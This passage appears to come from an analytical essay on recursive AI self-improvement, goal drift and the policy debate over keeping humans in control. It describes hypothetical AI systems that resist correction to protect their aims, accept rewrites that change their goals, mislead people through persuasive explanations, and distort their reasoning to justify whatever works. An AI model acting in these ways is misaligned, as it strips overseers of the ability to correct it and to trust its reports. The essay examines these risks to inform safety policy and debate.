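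If Omohundro is right, an agent would tend to keep its aims, whether good or bad. An agent that protects its aims from its own mistakes also has a reason to protect them from people who want to correct them. Developers would then have to get the aims right before the agent became able to resist correction.

The inequality also assumes that successors are equally capable, whereas the purpose of self-improvement is to make them more capable. Suppose a rewrite would double what an agent can achieve but has a 10 per cent chance of changing its aims, after which it would achieve nothing the agent now values. The expected result is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 times as good as staying the same, so the agent accepts. If it accepts ten such rewrites, the expected result is about 357 times as good, but the chance that its original aims have survived is only 35 per cent. An agent can therefore value its aims as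 Omohundro described and still accept a series of rewrites that will probably change them. The people who gave it those aims might much prefer a modest improvement to a 65 per cent chance of a powerful mind with unknown aims.

The agent would also have to know that the chance was 10 per cent. People can predict that a chess champion will win because they know the champion's goal, but an editor can't predict a more capable successor that way because the successor's goal is in doubt.

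Formal logic doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose an agent and its successor reason in the same formal system, and the successor will take any action it can prove is good. To approve the successor without working through all its future proofs, the agent must establish that whatever the system proves is true. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out by showing that a system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013.

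Trained networks have a more basic problem than Omohundro's agent, which could copy U into its successor like any other file. Nobody knows how to find a language model's aims among its weights, so any training that improves its abilities might also change its aims. Each version might then judge the next by aims that had already shifted. Suppose every rewrite moves a system's aims by one unit, too little for the system to object, but people would object to a total shift of 20 units. If the changes went in random directions, the aims would typically be about 10 units from the original after 100 rewrites (√100), within the 20-unit limit. If the changes all went in the same direction, the aims would be 100 units away.

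Software offers a partial remedy, because developers can keep the first version and have it judge every later one. This would prevent small changes from adding up unnoticed, but only as long as the first version could understand what the newest one was doing.

### Ants that give instructions

A system could keep its aims through every rewrite, obey people perfectly, and still fail them because their instructions didn't make sense for the choices it faced. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer illustrates this with a series of imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. He assumes that the technical problem of making the humans obey has been solved, and asks whether the ants would be happy with the result by their own standards.

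In the first memoir, the humans do work that ants can understand, such as building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. When the ants begin to die of a disease, the humans have no idea what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks.

The ants might instead give the humans a goal and let them work out how to achieve it. In the next memoir, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the ants and then kill them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants before the humans kill them. Writers on AI often tell similar stories, such as the one about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but people could have foreseen the flaw in most of them. Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and could not understand one even if the humans explained it.

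Various safeguards prevent the farms but make the humans less useful:

- *Humans may only give information.* They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, so a fungus kills the ants anyway.
- *Humans may take only actions that ants would recognise.* They can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they may not develop an antifungal drug.
- *Humans may do anything except alter the anthill.* They take over other planets to protect the ants on Earth, who don't know what a planet is and can never move to one.

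In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that could understand it would no longer be much like ants. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

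The story identifies a real dilemma. People can limit a system to actions they understand and lose much of what it could do for them, or they can allow other actions and lose the ability to judge what it does. But the comparison with ants assumes cognitive closure. No number of lessons could teach an ant what a disease is, whereas the grandmasters began to learn AlphaZero's ideas from a few puzzles. Conitzer acknowledges that many researchers have in mind a less extreme gap, which people could bridge with enough effort and help, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that nothing important lies beyond human understanding. In practice, people would face the ants' dilemma whenever they had to make a decision before they could learn the concept it involved.

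Conitzer also considers an AI that is not much more intelligent than people but can build one that is. People might ask it to align its successor, but it would know about as little as they do about how things look to a superintelligence.

### Reasons to be less worried

People already depend on things they don't understand. No one knows in detail how markets supply a large city with food, and few patients could follow their surgeon's reasoning. People rely instead on track records, competition and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit, and they are far better off than if they used only what they understood. If this is reasonable for markets and surgeons, a machine with an equally good record arguably shouldn't have to meet a higher standard.

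This refutes the idea that relying on something incomprehensible is always reckless. But a surgeon's record belongs to the person who will do the next operation, whereas a self-editing system's record may belong to an earlier version. Markets and hospitals are also made up of people, whose motives are broadly familiar, and some specialist usually understands each part. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's worry that within 5 to 20 years no human will understand finance, politics or science. The objection therefore supports relying on a machine only if its developers keep one version unchanged for long enough to establish a record and people can still replace it.

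A more hopeful reply is that an AI could explain itself. The grandmasters improved even though AlphaZero could not teach. An AI that surpassed people at everything would also be the best teacher they had ever had. Unlike ants and chimpanzees, people would have a teacher that could adapt each explanation to its listener and answer questions for as long as they liked.

That could greatly shrink the gap if the system's aims were good. If they weren't, its explanations would be least reliable when people most needed them, since a system that was very good at teaching could also be very good at misleading. Even a system without bad aims could give misleading explanations if its training rewarded convincing explanations instead of true ones. People can guard against this by using an explanation to predict what the system will do next and checking the prediction, but only where they could tell whether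 it came true.

The third reason for optimism is that language models learned from human writing, which includes much of what people have thought about how to behave. Omohundro's agent could have any aim, but a model trained on novels, laws and letters might acquire something like ordinary human decency, and would understand what people meant by a request. Some developers build on this by training a model on examples of good conduct or by strengthening the well-behaved characters it has learned to imitate.

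Pachocki considers this one of the two main methods of alignment, but thinks it can fail under further training. A model with decent habits of thought that is trained to achieve very hard objectives can learn to distort its reasoning to justify whatever works. He says this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. Human writing is also full of betrayal and conquest, so a mind that stayed close to it would not necessarily be safe with great power. The objection is strongest for the first versions of a self-editing system and weakens as later versions learn less from people and more from rewards.

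### Pacing, prohibition and defence

Pachocki proposes that researchers direct automated research towards alignment and monitoring, with people still taking part in each round of improvement, and that companies also slow down together when their confidence in safety falls behind. He wants companies' voluntary safety policies to become mandatory conditions for further development, which auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

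He also explains why voluntary restraint may not be enough. OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it believes it would otherwise fall behind, though he doesn't think greatly accelerating such research is right for the field as a whole. If every company reasons this way, they will all go faster than any of them thinks wise.

A mandatory safety bar would depend on tests that may not detect bad aims, but it could still help by requiring companies to show that a system is safe before continuing. Not understanding the system would then be a reason to stop. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which Omohundro signed, asks for such a requirement and would apply it even to systems used only internally, which matters because a system can rewrite itself without being released. The statement also asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it is safe,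 using a threshold that independent experts verify. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders including those of Germany, Canada and Kenya had signed three days earlier, calls for human control and mandatory testing before release but doesn't mention self-improvement. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Mark Brakel (2026) welcomed the Finnish document on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and called for limits on self-improvement and for technology that could verify an agreement between the United States and China.

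Others want a ban. The American congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models from recursively improving themselves, or from changing their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also place independent auditors inside the leading companies and make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards. Shutdown controls are ordinary code, so an auditor could check whether a system had altered them. A ban on changing objectives would be much harder to enforce, because nobody can locate a network's objectives and any retraining might change them.

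Lawmakers would also have to define what they were banning. According to the Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some companies apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any contribution by AI to improving models, and others only to a fully autonomous process. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls the pursuit of full autonomy probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". The computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A broad ban would therefore outlaw common practice, while a narrow one might permit AI to improve models as long as a person approved every change, even without understanding any of them. Anthropic, which says that Claude leads 26 per cent of its model research under human supervision, falls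 between the two definitions. Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses how to separate routine development from the kind that needs stronger safeguards. The campaign has also criticised individual companies, as in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Microsoft is writing the priority into its models' instructions. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft that should guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human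 control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get round the rules.

This ranking makes sense given uncertainty about aims, because a system that accepts correction gives people time to discover their mistakes. But the code works only if models extend it correctly to new situations, which the Hugging Face agents failed to do. It would also have to survive every rewrite. And like Conitzer's ants, people can prohibit only the losses of control they can imagine.

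The main argument for continuing to develop AI quickly is defence. Pachocki thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new kinds of protection. Kahn finds this circular, because the proposed protection against powerful AI is more powerful AI. It isn't circular if dangerous systems will arrive whatever careful developers do, just as a country may need an army because its neighbours have one. But it justifies only defences that can match the likely attackers, not the most capable system possible, and if all the leading developers slowed down, defenders could rely on less capable systems. A defensive system also has to be trustworthy. If nobody can tell what its goals are, giving it access to critical infrastructure adds to the danger it was meant to reduce. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become an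 excuse for recklessness.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

All these proposals assume that people want to stay in control. In November 2026 the industry began to argue in public about whether people always should. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Those who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If an AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it might even be unethical.

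Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, although he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

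Amodei denied favouring the surrender of human free will and called the suggestion "absurd". According to Castro, he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished an AI that governs people from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He said that automation may have to slow or stop where AI develops its own successors without adequate human supervision. In his view, rivals who speak of human control are making much the same products as Anthropic. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

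His distinction between governing and completing a task explains why the comparison with cars has limits. A passenger chooses the destination, and anyone can count crashes. A system that ran an economy would have to decide which outcomes mattered, and people might wait years to learn whether it had decided well. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a long series of completed tasks can settle a policy question before anyone votes on it.

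A voluntary handover would also make two of the added premises easier to satisfy. The system would not need to escape to act in the world, because people would have given it access. People might also become unable to correct the system because they had stopped practising the work it did for them. A hospital that let an AI make every diagnosis could legally take the job back at any time, but after 20 years it might have no doctors who knew how to do it.
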